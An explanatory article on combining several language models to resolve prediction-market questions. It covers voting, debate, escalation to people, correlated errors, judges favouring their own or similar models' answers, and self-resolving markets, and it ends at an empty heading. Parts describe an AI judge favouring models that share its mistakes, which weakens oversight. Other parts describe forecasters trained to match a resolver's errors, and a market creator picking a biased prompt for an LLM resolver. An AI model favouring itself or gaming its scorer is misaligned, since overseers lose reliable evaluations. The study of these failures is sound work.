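To guard against one model's mistakes, a platform can ask several models and combine their answers. It can have them vote, have them discuss the question before voting, or send the question to a person when they disagree. In a May 2026 paper, Kota examines all three on the same prediction market questions and publishes enough figures to check why each succeeded or failed.

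### Three models on 1,189 questions

Kota gave 1,189 resolved questions from KalshiBench, a collection of past Kalshi markets, to DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model. All three used the same search results and answered YES or NO, with a confidence from 0 to 1.

In the voting design, the models answered separately and the majority decided the result. A weighted version counted each vote in proportion to the model's confidence, so one model at 0.95 could outvote two at 0.45. In the debate design, each model gave an answer, read the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, and answered again. The majority of the second answers decided the result.

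| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 966 | 81.2% |
| OpenAI's model alone | 979 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 980 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 986 | 82.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 992 | 83.4% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 905 | 76.1% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by 12 questions. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant but reports no test, and a gap this small could well be due to chance. The questions also overlap, because 486 of the 703 underlying markets supplied more than one question (for example, one for each company that might go public).

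The paper's text lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano but its tables list GPT-4o, so it's unclear which one was used. Either way, all three models were well behind the best available in May 2026, so a current resolver would probably score higher.

Kota also compares these scores with 69.3%, described as the best earlier result on KalshiBench, but that figure measured prediction. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, created the benchmark to test forecasting and used 300 questions that closed after the models' training data ended. Nel told each model that it was an expert forecaster and asked it to predict the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.3%, while always answering NO would have scored 60%. Kota says the models in Nel's test could search the web, but Nel describes no search. Kota's own models could read pages published after the event, so their higher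 scores are very weak evidence on whether several models resolve questions better than one.

### Why voting gained so little

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more accurate than any one of them. If three resolvers are each right 82% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

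0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

Kota's majority vote reached only 82.9%, because the models tended to be wrong about the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if one model's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. For Kota's three pairs of models it was 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. With an error rate of 18% and a correlation of 0.6, the chance that two models are both wrong is:

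0.18² + 0.6 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.121

When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about two-thirds of the time (0.121 / 0.18). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong at a rate of 0.032 instead of 0.121.

Kota reports how often each pair of models was wrong together, which is enough to work out how many models were wrong on each question:

| Models that were wrong | Questions expected if errors were unrelated | Actual questions |
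|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 864 |
| One | 432 | 122 |
| Two | 95 | 89 |
| All three | 7 | 114 |

A vote among three models can correct a mistake only when one model is wrong and the other two are right. That happened on 122 questions, compared with the 432 expected if the models' errors were independent. The number of questions that two models got wrong was close to what independence predicts, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the 114 questions that all three got wrong.

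Voting can also override a model that is right. The majority corrected DeepSeek on 25 questions that only it had got wrong, but overruled it on 19 that only it had got right, for a net gain of six. The weighted vote beat the best single model by 3.2 percentage points on politics, but on elections it scored 91.3%, below the best single model's 95.0%. Kota reviewed the election questions and found that one model had sometimes been right when the other two were wrong.

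### Larger and newer panels

Some of this correlation may come from the shared search, since a missing page misleads every model that relies on it. But models also share errors when they have everything they need. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

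9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

By the same formula, Kota's three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. The panel of nine scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. Kohli also tried weighting the models by their measured accuracy and estimating their typical mistakes, but the best reliable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve.

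Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

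Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but may also make it less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel scored 71.3% on one dataset, higher than any other panel they tried. On the other dataset it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% from three frontier models alone.

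A large panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Taking several votes from one model also adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

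Voting is still reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Kohli's panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points, and finding the best member requires a set of questions with trusted answers. A platform that has such a set may do better using the strongest model alone and spending the savings on better searches.

### What the debate changed

Kota's debate design got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote. The paper attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confidently wrong model persuades a correct one to change its answer. Earlier experiments with misleading arguments showed that this can happen, but Kota's own counts don't support it as the main cause.

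The three models gave 3,567 first-round answers and changed only 88 after reading each other's reasoning. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two right answers. Even if every harmful change had reversed a majority verdict, the debate could have made the verdict wrong on at most 45 of the 81 questions.

Undoing the changes gives each model's score before it had read anyone else's reasoning:

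| Model | Correct in the voting design | Correct in the debate's first round | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 979 | 894 | 884 |
| DeepSeek | 980 | 906 | 912 |
| Llama | 966 | 906 | 908 |

Nearly all of the loss had therefore occurred before the models exchanged any arguments. In the first round, the models agreed unanimously on 1,002 questions, so there was no opposing verdict to argue for, and they were wrong on 198 of them. In the voting design, they agreed on 978 and were wrong on 114.

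Kota describes the first round as identical to the voting design, but the published prompts differ. The debate prompt tells the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and asks for detailed step-by-step reasoning. The voting prompt omits "only", so the models may have used memory to fill gaps in the search results. The request for step-by-step reasoning may also have hurt the debate's accuracy. When Kohli added such a request, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and its errors became more correlated. These explanations are guesses, and rerunning the voting design with the debate's first prompt would test them.

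The results for OpenAI's model show some sign of harmful persuasion, since it abandoned 26 right answers and corrected only 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek, by contrast, abandoned three right answers and corrected nine wrong ones. Kota suggests that OpenAI's model did worse because its errors were the least correlated with the others', so it was more often alone when it was right. That is plausible, but a net loss of ten answers is too small to establish it. Kota gives a real example of each of the four other types of failure, but not of this one.

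The instructions probably limited persuasion, because they told each model to change its answer only if it found a specific error in its own analysis, such as a misread date or an overlooked source. A debate that pressed the models to agree could have done more damage.

### Discussion compared with a second look

Every participant in Kota's debate also votes, unlike advocates assigned to opposite sides. Other experiments usually find that this kind of discussion adds little to a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small Qwen model on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a majority vote of five averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate arrangements averaged 73.8%.

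Choi and colleagues also prove that discussion can't help on average if models treat each other's answers simply as votes. Suppose a model's belief is like a bag of five balls, three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It hears the answer of an identical copy and adds a ball for that answer. Its chance of being right becomes either 4/6 or 3/6, and on average it stays the same:

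0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

The proof leaves out the quality of the arguments. If models can recognise a good argument, right answers will attract more support than wrong ones, and discussion can help.

An experiment also needs to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of answering twice. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when each copy was asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. This step raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 76.2% to 77.4%. Accuracy was also 77.4% when the copies read each other's reasoning, which used 57% more text.

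Models did learn from each other in that experiment. When at least one copy was right, wrong copies switched to a right answer more often than correct copies switched to a wrong one. But for nearly half of the wrong answers that remained after the private second look, there was no correct copy to learn from, which is again the problem of shared errors.

Discussion can also lead a correct model to adopt a wrong majority's answer. In a debate among three copies of another small model, *SLMJury* (2026) found that a correct copy gave up its answer in 35–40% of initial disagreements. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the copies agreed on most questions from the start.

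A panel's makeup may affect which judges change their answers. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three to seven judges, who read a debate and then either discussed it or voted. In panels of copies of the same model, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than wrong minorities corrected theirs, but in mixed panels the pattern reversed. No method significantly improved the accuracy of the model panels. For people, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, possibly because their errors had less in common than the models' errors did.

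Discussion can also go wrong for reasons other than persuasion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates conformity from two other causes: models doing worse with longer prompts, and faults in the rule that combines several answers into one. Kota's experiment has no condition that would distinguish these three causes.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Disagreement between the models was more useful as a sign that the answer might be wrong than as a starting point for discussion. When Kota's three models voted the same way, they were right 88.3% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time.

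A platform can use this to resolve the clearer questions automatically and escalate the others to a person. Kota also divided cases by the models' average confidence, at the median of 0.91. Among unanimous verdicts, accuracy was 97.9% above the median and 75.4% below it. When the models disagreed, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

| What the system resolves automatically | Share of questions | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Questions left for people |
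|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts with high confidence | 47.4% | 97.9% | 12 | 626 |
| All unanimous verdicts | 82.3% | 88.3% | 114 | 211 |
| Every question | 100% | 82.9% | 203 | 0 |

The middle option's average accuracy of 88% makes it look better than it is. Moving to it from the strictest rule adds 415 automatic verdicts, of which 102 are wrong. The 75% accuracy of those added verdicts is a better guide for choosing between the rules than the overall average.

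The choice also depends on what a person's time costs. If each manual resolution takes the 13 minutes that Bosse and colleagues measured, and people make no mistakes, the cost of preventing one error differs greatly between the three groups:

| Group sent to people | Hours of work | Errors prevented | Time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split votes (211) | 46 | 89 | 31 minutes |
| Unanimous, low confidence (415) | 90 | 102 | 53 minutes |
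| Unanimous, high confidence (563) | 122 | 12 | 10 hours |

When a market has millions of dollars at stake, an hour of checking is worth spending to prevent a wrong payout. For a benchmark with thousands of questions, it might be better to accept a few errors or drop the uncertain questions. But dropping them would make the benchmark easier, since they are probably harder to resolve.

People also make mistakes, particularly on the questions that divide models. If they got 95% of the 626 escalated questions right, they would add about 31 errors to the system's 12, and overall accuracy would be 96.4%. If they got 85% right, it would be about 91%. Having people reach their own verdict before they see the models' reasoning may help. Kota cites a study by Bansal and others in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

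The 97.9% may not hold for new questions. Kota chose the dividing line using the same questions that were used to measure accuracy, and sampling error alone gives a range from about 96% to 99%. Other attempts to set such thresholds have had mixed results. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests methods that withhold verdicts that seem too uncertain and aim to keep the rate of agreement with people at or above a minimum the user chooses. With one set of three models, the paper's own method met the chosen minimum in 94.8% of runs on one dataset but in only 51.6% on another.

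### Errors that unanimous votes hide

Sending cases to people only when the models disagree can't catch an error that every model makes. The verdict was unanimous on 114 of the 203 questions that Kota's majority got wrong, so sending only the split votes to people would have missed more than half of the errors. Adding the confidence rule would have caught all but 12, while sending people more than half of the questions.

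In one shared error, all three models answered NO when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten pages the search returned about the season's hosts mentioned him. The models were also wrong about whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search had found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that a forecast can't show what happened, but still answered NO.

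In both cases, the agreement shows only that three models drew the same conclusion from the same incomplete pages. Letting each model run its own search would make the votes more independent, though Kota did not test this. It would also partly protect against a planted page, which reaches every model when they share one search.

Sometimes the models were reasonably cautious, but the format allowed only YES or NO. A third question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law. All three models answered NO, but the question had resolved YES. "Not enough evidence" would have been a better answer than either.

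Kota proposes adding that option, so that two abstentions and one YES would go to a person instead of resolving the question. A system could also search again before abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that looks for more evidence when it is uncertain and abstains if it still can't decide. It answered substantially more factual questions than simpler versions did while keeping its error rate under control. Searching again would probably help with the Medicaid question, where the models could identify what was missing, but less with the Glen Powell question, where ten relevant pages made the evidence look complete.

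To find the errors that agreement and confidence both miss, someone has to check a random sample of the verdicts that look safe. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that judges share. At the error rate in Kota's safest group, a person who checked 50 verdicts would find about one error, and would need to check several hundred to notice reliably that the rate had doubled.

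## When the resolver is also a forecaster

A resolver's mistakes affect a ranking more when one forecaster tends to make the same mistakes than when they hurt every forecaster equally. Such overlap is likely when one model does both jobs. Bosse and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as their main resolver and as one of their forecasters, and it finished first. People can hold both roles too, for example by voting on how to resolve a market in which they have bet, and the bet can give them a reason to vote for an answer they know is wrong.

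### What random mistakes do to scores

Suppose a resolver gets 5% of questions wrong, at random. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, the question can resolve YES because the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or because it doesn't happen and the resolver gets it wrong:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

More generally, if the event's probability is p and the resolver reverses the outcome at rate e, the chance of a YES resolution is:

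e + (1 − 2e) × p

Suppose a resolver gets 5% of questions wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no. A forecaster then gets the best expected Brier score by giving the probability that the resolver will answer yes. Someone who believes a yes is 98% likely to be correct should therefore forecast 93%, and someone who believes it is 2% likely should forecast 7%. A forecast of 50% needs no adjustment.

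The adjustment improves the expected score by only about 0.002, but that can change who wins. Suppose every event in a set has a 98% chance of happening. Cara correctly gives 98% each time, while Dan is too cautious and gives 92%:

| | Expected score, perfect resolver | Expected score, resolver wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cara, 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0657 |
| Dan, 92% | 0.0232 | 0.0635 |

Cara is the better forecaster, but the resolver's mistakes put Dan ahead. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the general tendency of noise in recorded outcomes to favour more spread-out forecasts. According to the paper, rankings can also go wrong when the amount of noise differs between forecasters. That could happen if one forecaster mostly answered sports questions, which resolvers rarely get wrong, and another mostly answered politics questions.

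If the error rate is known, it is possible to correct the scores. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that a corrected score can equal, on average, the score that a perfect resolver would have given. When the resolver errs equally often in both directions, the corrected score for a question is:

[(1 − e) × (score under the resolution) − e × (score under the opposite resolution)] / (1 − 2e)

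If Cara gives 98%, her corrected score is −0.053 if the question resolves YES and 1.014 if it resolves NO. Neither is a possible Brier score. But if the event happened, she has a 95% chance of getting −0.053 and a 5% chance of getting 1.014. Her expected score is therefore 0.0004, the same as with a perfect resolver.

The resolver may give wrong YES and wrong NO answers at different rates, so the correction needs both rates. The expert who checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' resolutions found one wrong YES and one wrong NO, far too few errors to estimate either rate.

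Liu and Chen also give a way to estimate the error rates from participants' answers, without knowing any outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies a method of this kind to forecasts of whether published studies would replicate. The estimate relies on participants making unrelated errors. Suppose two models each resolve 5% of questions wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and one can calculate the 5% error rate from that figure. If they share half their errors, they will disagree on only 5% of questions, and the same calculation will give an error rate of 2.6%.

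### Mistakes that favour one forecaster

Suppose a question should resolve NO. Model A gave 70% and Model B gave 40%, so B should get the better score. The resolver wrongly answers YES:

| Resolution | Model A, 70% | Model B, 40% | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO (correct) | 0.49 | 0.16 | B, by 0.33 |
| YES (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.36 | A, by 0.27 |

The mistake moves the comparison by 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60 in A's favour, which is twice the gap of 0.30 between the forecasts. The same rule holds for any pair of forecasts. If a and b are the two probabilities and z is the resolution (1 for YES, 0 for NO), the difference between the scores is:

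(a − z)² − (b − z)² = a² − b² − 2z(a − b)

Changing z from 0 to 1 therefore changes the difference by 2(a − b). If both forecasters gave the same probability, a wrong resolution doesn't affect the comparison.

In weather forecasting, the recorded outcomes can share errors with a forecaster. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compares AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on forecasts of record heat. Researchers usually check such forecasts against one of two datasets of estimated past global temperatures, ERA5 and HRES-fc0. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases of record heat and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

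The main AI models in the study were trained partly on HRES-fc0. They clearly beat the physics-based model when HRES-fc0 supplied the outcomes, but the results were mixed with ERA5, and the physics-based model sometimes won. Most of the AI models' losses came from records that appeared only in HRES-fc0 and to which they had given high probabilities. Another AI model, trained on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern.

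The researchers then checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. The models trained on HRES-fc0 again beat the physics-based model, with Brier scores for record heat that were 7% to 19% better. Both datasets use station readings, so this check was not fully independent, but no model had trained on the readings directly. Shared errors had not created the AI models' lead, though nobody could have known that from HRES-fc0 alone.

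### Gemini 3 Pro in both roles

In Bosse and colleagues' ranking, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, a lead of 0.015 for Gemini. Suppose that 2% of the resolutions are wrong, as in the expert's sample (leaving aside the two missed annulments), that every one of them favours Gemini, and that the two forecasts on those questions are 0.3 apart. The errors would then improve Gemini's score relative to GPT-5's by:

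0.02 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.012

Gemini's true lead would be only 0.003, and at an error rate of 2.5% it would be zero. The expert's sample is compatible with error rates from about 0.6% to 7%, so both rates are plausible.

The assumption that every error favours Gemini is much harder to believe. If three-quarters of the errors favoured Gemini and one-quarter favoured GPT-5, with the same gaps, the shift would be 0.006. An even split would produce no shift. The calculation tests how well the ranking would hold up if the errors were biased, and provides no evidence that the resolutions are biased.

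Some features of the study suggest that the real effect was small. Gemini 3 Pro made its forecasts from web research that GPT-5 had gathered, so both models saw the same evidence and their forecasts may usually have been less than 0.3 apart. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the forecasters, settled the questions on which the Gemini resolvers disagreed. Two older Gemini models also took part as forecasters and finished last, behind even GPT-5 Mini, despite belonging to the resolver's family. They used different research, though, so their results don't isolate the effect of sharing a family with the resolver.

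On the other hand, resolvers probably make most of their mistakes when evidence is thin, and a model's expectations can then take the place of evidence. For example, the Gemini resolvers wrongly answered NO when they found no report of new Venezuela-related sanctions. If the Gemini forecaster had also given the sanctions a low probability, the wrong resolution rewarded it for sharing the resolvers' expectation.

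Bosse and colleagues' statistical checks can't rule out that the choice of resolver affected the ranking. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every one. But each resample reuses the same resolutions, so the test shows only that Gemini's lead did not depend on a lucky choice of questions. They did not publish scores with another model as the resolver. Running Opus on all 1,499 questions, instead of only the disputed ones, would be a simple way to check whether the ranking holds.

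### Whether models prefer their own answers

Most research on models that are both judge and contestant has looked at grading, where the judge reads the answers it scores. Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own outputs, or those of similar models, more favourably than they deserve. In a 2024 study, Panickssery and others had models compare summaries of news articles and found that self-preference correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

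A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. But a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to that question, and may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations. They take questions the judge got wrong and ask it to choose between its own answer and a better one. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and ask again. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

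Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time on one multiple-choice test. It chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so self-preference accounts for 19 percentage points. The same correction reduced most of the other effects much more. Across 37,448 comparisons in repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

On the news summaries from the 2024 study, no self-preference remained after the correction. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. These figures come from only 59 and 104 examples, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested are small or old. They found that larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction,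 so the low average may not hold for current models.

A judge's scores seem to depend more on who it is told wrote an answer than on whether it wrote the answer itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer, so that a model's skill could not confound the results. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

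### Judges and models that think alike

Hiding the author's name doesn't help if the judge accepts an answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 8,707 difficult questions. Nine judges used only their own knowledge to decide whether 39 models' written answers were correct. The models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions showed how accurate they were and how much their mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

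As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller, weaker model from its own family above a stronger one from another family. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, and the pattern was not limited to models from one family. After Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and later studies of voting panels found the same.

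Resolvers should be less affected by this than Goel and colleagues' judges were, because they can look things up. If an official notice gives the date a tram line opened, the resolver's prior beliefs hardly matter. They matter much more when a search finds nothing, or when the resolver must decide what counts as a "suit". A forecaster from the same model family is likely to have based its forecast on the same interpretation months earlier.

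A judge can also share habits with a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

The researchers measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Averaging this over both students in a pair gives the leakage score. For students based on the Mistral 7B model, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the scores were:

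| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different model, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, and Li and colleagues found the least on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to do so was 82% accurate, so the students must have picked up some recognisable traits. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

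### When the person deciding has a bet

A biased model may at least be giving its best judgment, but a person with money on the outcome has a reason to ignore theirs. Asking a more knowledgeable person with the same stake would not remove that reason.

Suppose a UMA token holder thinks a question should resolve NO but owns 10,000 YES shares in its market, each worth $1 if it resolves YES. If voting against the final outcome would cost her $200 of her stake, voting YES pays whenever it raises the chance of a YES resolution by more than two percentage points. One vote from someone with few tokens won't do that, but a vote from one of the handful of holders who control much of the voting power easily could. UMA's penalty also depends on agreement with the other voters, so if she expects them to choose YES, both her shares and the penalty give her a reason to vote YES.

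On Manifold, a question's creator can bet on it and then resolve it without anyone else's vote. Moderators leave defensible resolutions alone, so when a question is ambiguous enough that either answer is defensible, the creator can choose the one that favors their bet.

A language model has no bet of its own, as Hall points out in an article for a16z crypto, but the person who chooses the model and writes its prompt might. A market's creator could try 20 reasonable prompts on the likely outcomes, pick the one most favourable to YES, publicly commit to it before trading opens, and then buy YES shares. Traders could inspect the prompt, but few would test it as thoroughly as the creator had. This would be harder to do if someone else chose the prompt from a short list of standard ones.

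### Forecasting the judge

Traders and forecasters can profit from a resolver's mistakes without influencing it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the US Treasury will add certain names to its sanctions list. If the resolver would miss half of such additions and never answers YES when nothing was added, the chance of a YES resolution is 30%.

| Forecast | What the forecaster knows | Expected Brier score |
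|---|---|---|
| 60% | How likely the sanctions are | 0.30 |
| 30% | How likely a YES resolution is | 0.21 |

The forecaster who has studied the resolver wins by much more than the 0.002 at stake in the earlier example with random errors. The forecaster who lost would be more useful to a policymaker who wanted to know about the sanctions.

If traders know this about the resolver, the market price will also be near 30 cents. An outsider who sees 30 cents can't tell whether traders think the sanctions are unlikely or think the resolver will overlook them.

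A forecasting model could learn to match a resolver's mistakes without anyone intending it. Researchers train such models by rewarding accurate predictions on large sets of past questions. If another model resolved those questions and usually answered NO when it found no news, training will reward low probabilities for events that rarely make the news. The trained forecaster would then do well on any benchmark with the same resolver and worse on one resolved by careful people.

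Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how strong this could be. The leakage score was 23.6% when students learned to imitate their teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when they mainly learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Training on resolutions is closer to the second case, since the forecaster sees only verdicts. But the study tested chatbot answers, where style matters a lot, so the figure for forecasting could be quite different.

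### Using forecasts in place of an outcome

So far, the overlap between forecasting and resolving has been a source of error. But forecasters may be the only possible resolvers for some questions, because the outcome is a century away or no outcome will ever settle them. For example, no outcome will show how many lives a mask mandate would have saved if the government had introduced one. Researchers have proposed scoring each forecaster's answers to such questions against other forecasters' answers.

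*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict them is to work hard on the question itself.

They tested the idea on questions that did have outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed to be closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw for the same prizes. The results are in standardised units, and lower numbers mean smaller errors:

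| Reward | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding people for closeness to the superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for real accuracy on central forecasts, and slightly worse when they also had to say how uncertain they were. Both methods clearly beat the random draw. The result is encouraging, though participants knew the panel was exceptionally accurate, and a hard-working forecaster could find good data on the questions.

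Karger and colleagues list several ways in which the method could fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, or they may be lazy, or collude with friends on the other team. They may also ignore a valuable piece of information because they doubt that the other team has it. The proposed answer to this last problem is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%:

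0.90⁵⁰ = 0.005

Fifty copies of one language model would give less protection, because they would run similar searches and mostly find or miss the article together. The chance that all of them miss it could be much closer to 90% than to 0.5%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the idea into a market that needs no outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market may end at random. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and the market pays each earlier trader according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was q₀, the trader's is q and the final one is r, the payment is:

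r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose Ana raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. She earns 0.25 if the final forecast is 90% and loses 0.26 if it is 30%.

The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own. But a trader could try to mislead that person. The payment also gives traders a reason to push the final forecast towards certainty, because confident forecasts that roughly agree can pay better than uncertain ones that match exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few traders a flat fee and score only the earlier ones. By the time the market ends, enough new information has arrived to outweigh any one trader's attempt to mislead.

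Honest forecasting is then provably an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders are fully rational and indifferent to risk, and that they agree on the probabilities before seeing any private information. Each trader's information must be informative, but only up to a limit, and different information must lead to different forecasts. The pieces of information must also be independent of each other given the true answer.

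Language models are likely to violate the assumption that forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose five models in a market start at 50%, and each finds a report that is twice as likely to appear if the answer is YES as if it is NO. If the five reports are independent, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and the forecast should rise to 97%. If all five models found the same report, the odds should double only once, and the forecast should rise to 67%. But each model sees only that the others have raised their forecasts. If it treats every rise as new evidence, the market will still reach 97% and pay every model that raised the forecast.

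Traders in an ordinary market would eventually lose money for this overconfidence when real outcomes came in, but in a self-resolving market the final forecaster probably shares the mistake. Shared interpretations also go uncorrected. If every trader is a copy of one model, a market on whether Zelensky wore a suit will settle on that model's idea of a suit, and the payments will not show that people disagree.

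*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, doubts that self-resolving markets would work even with people. It compares them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value, whose price depends only on what others will pay. A market on whether scientific findings would replicate correctly predicted 75% of the results, and the replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The review notes that this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected the actual results to determine their pay when they made their forecasts.

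The proof partly answers the bubble objection. If all traders repeat the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast or earns anything, so honest reports earn more. But an equilibrium shows only that honesty can sustain itself, and real traders may never reach it. Srinivasan and colleagues regard experiments as the most important next step, and note that tests of related methods have had mixed results. They also suggest that an organiser who has trusted forecasters could put them at the end of the market. For a market of language models, that would mean ending with people who do their own research, or at least with models whose errors overlap less.

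### Choosing a remedy

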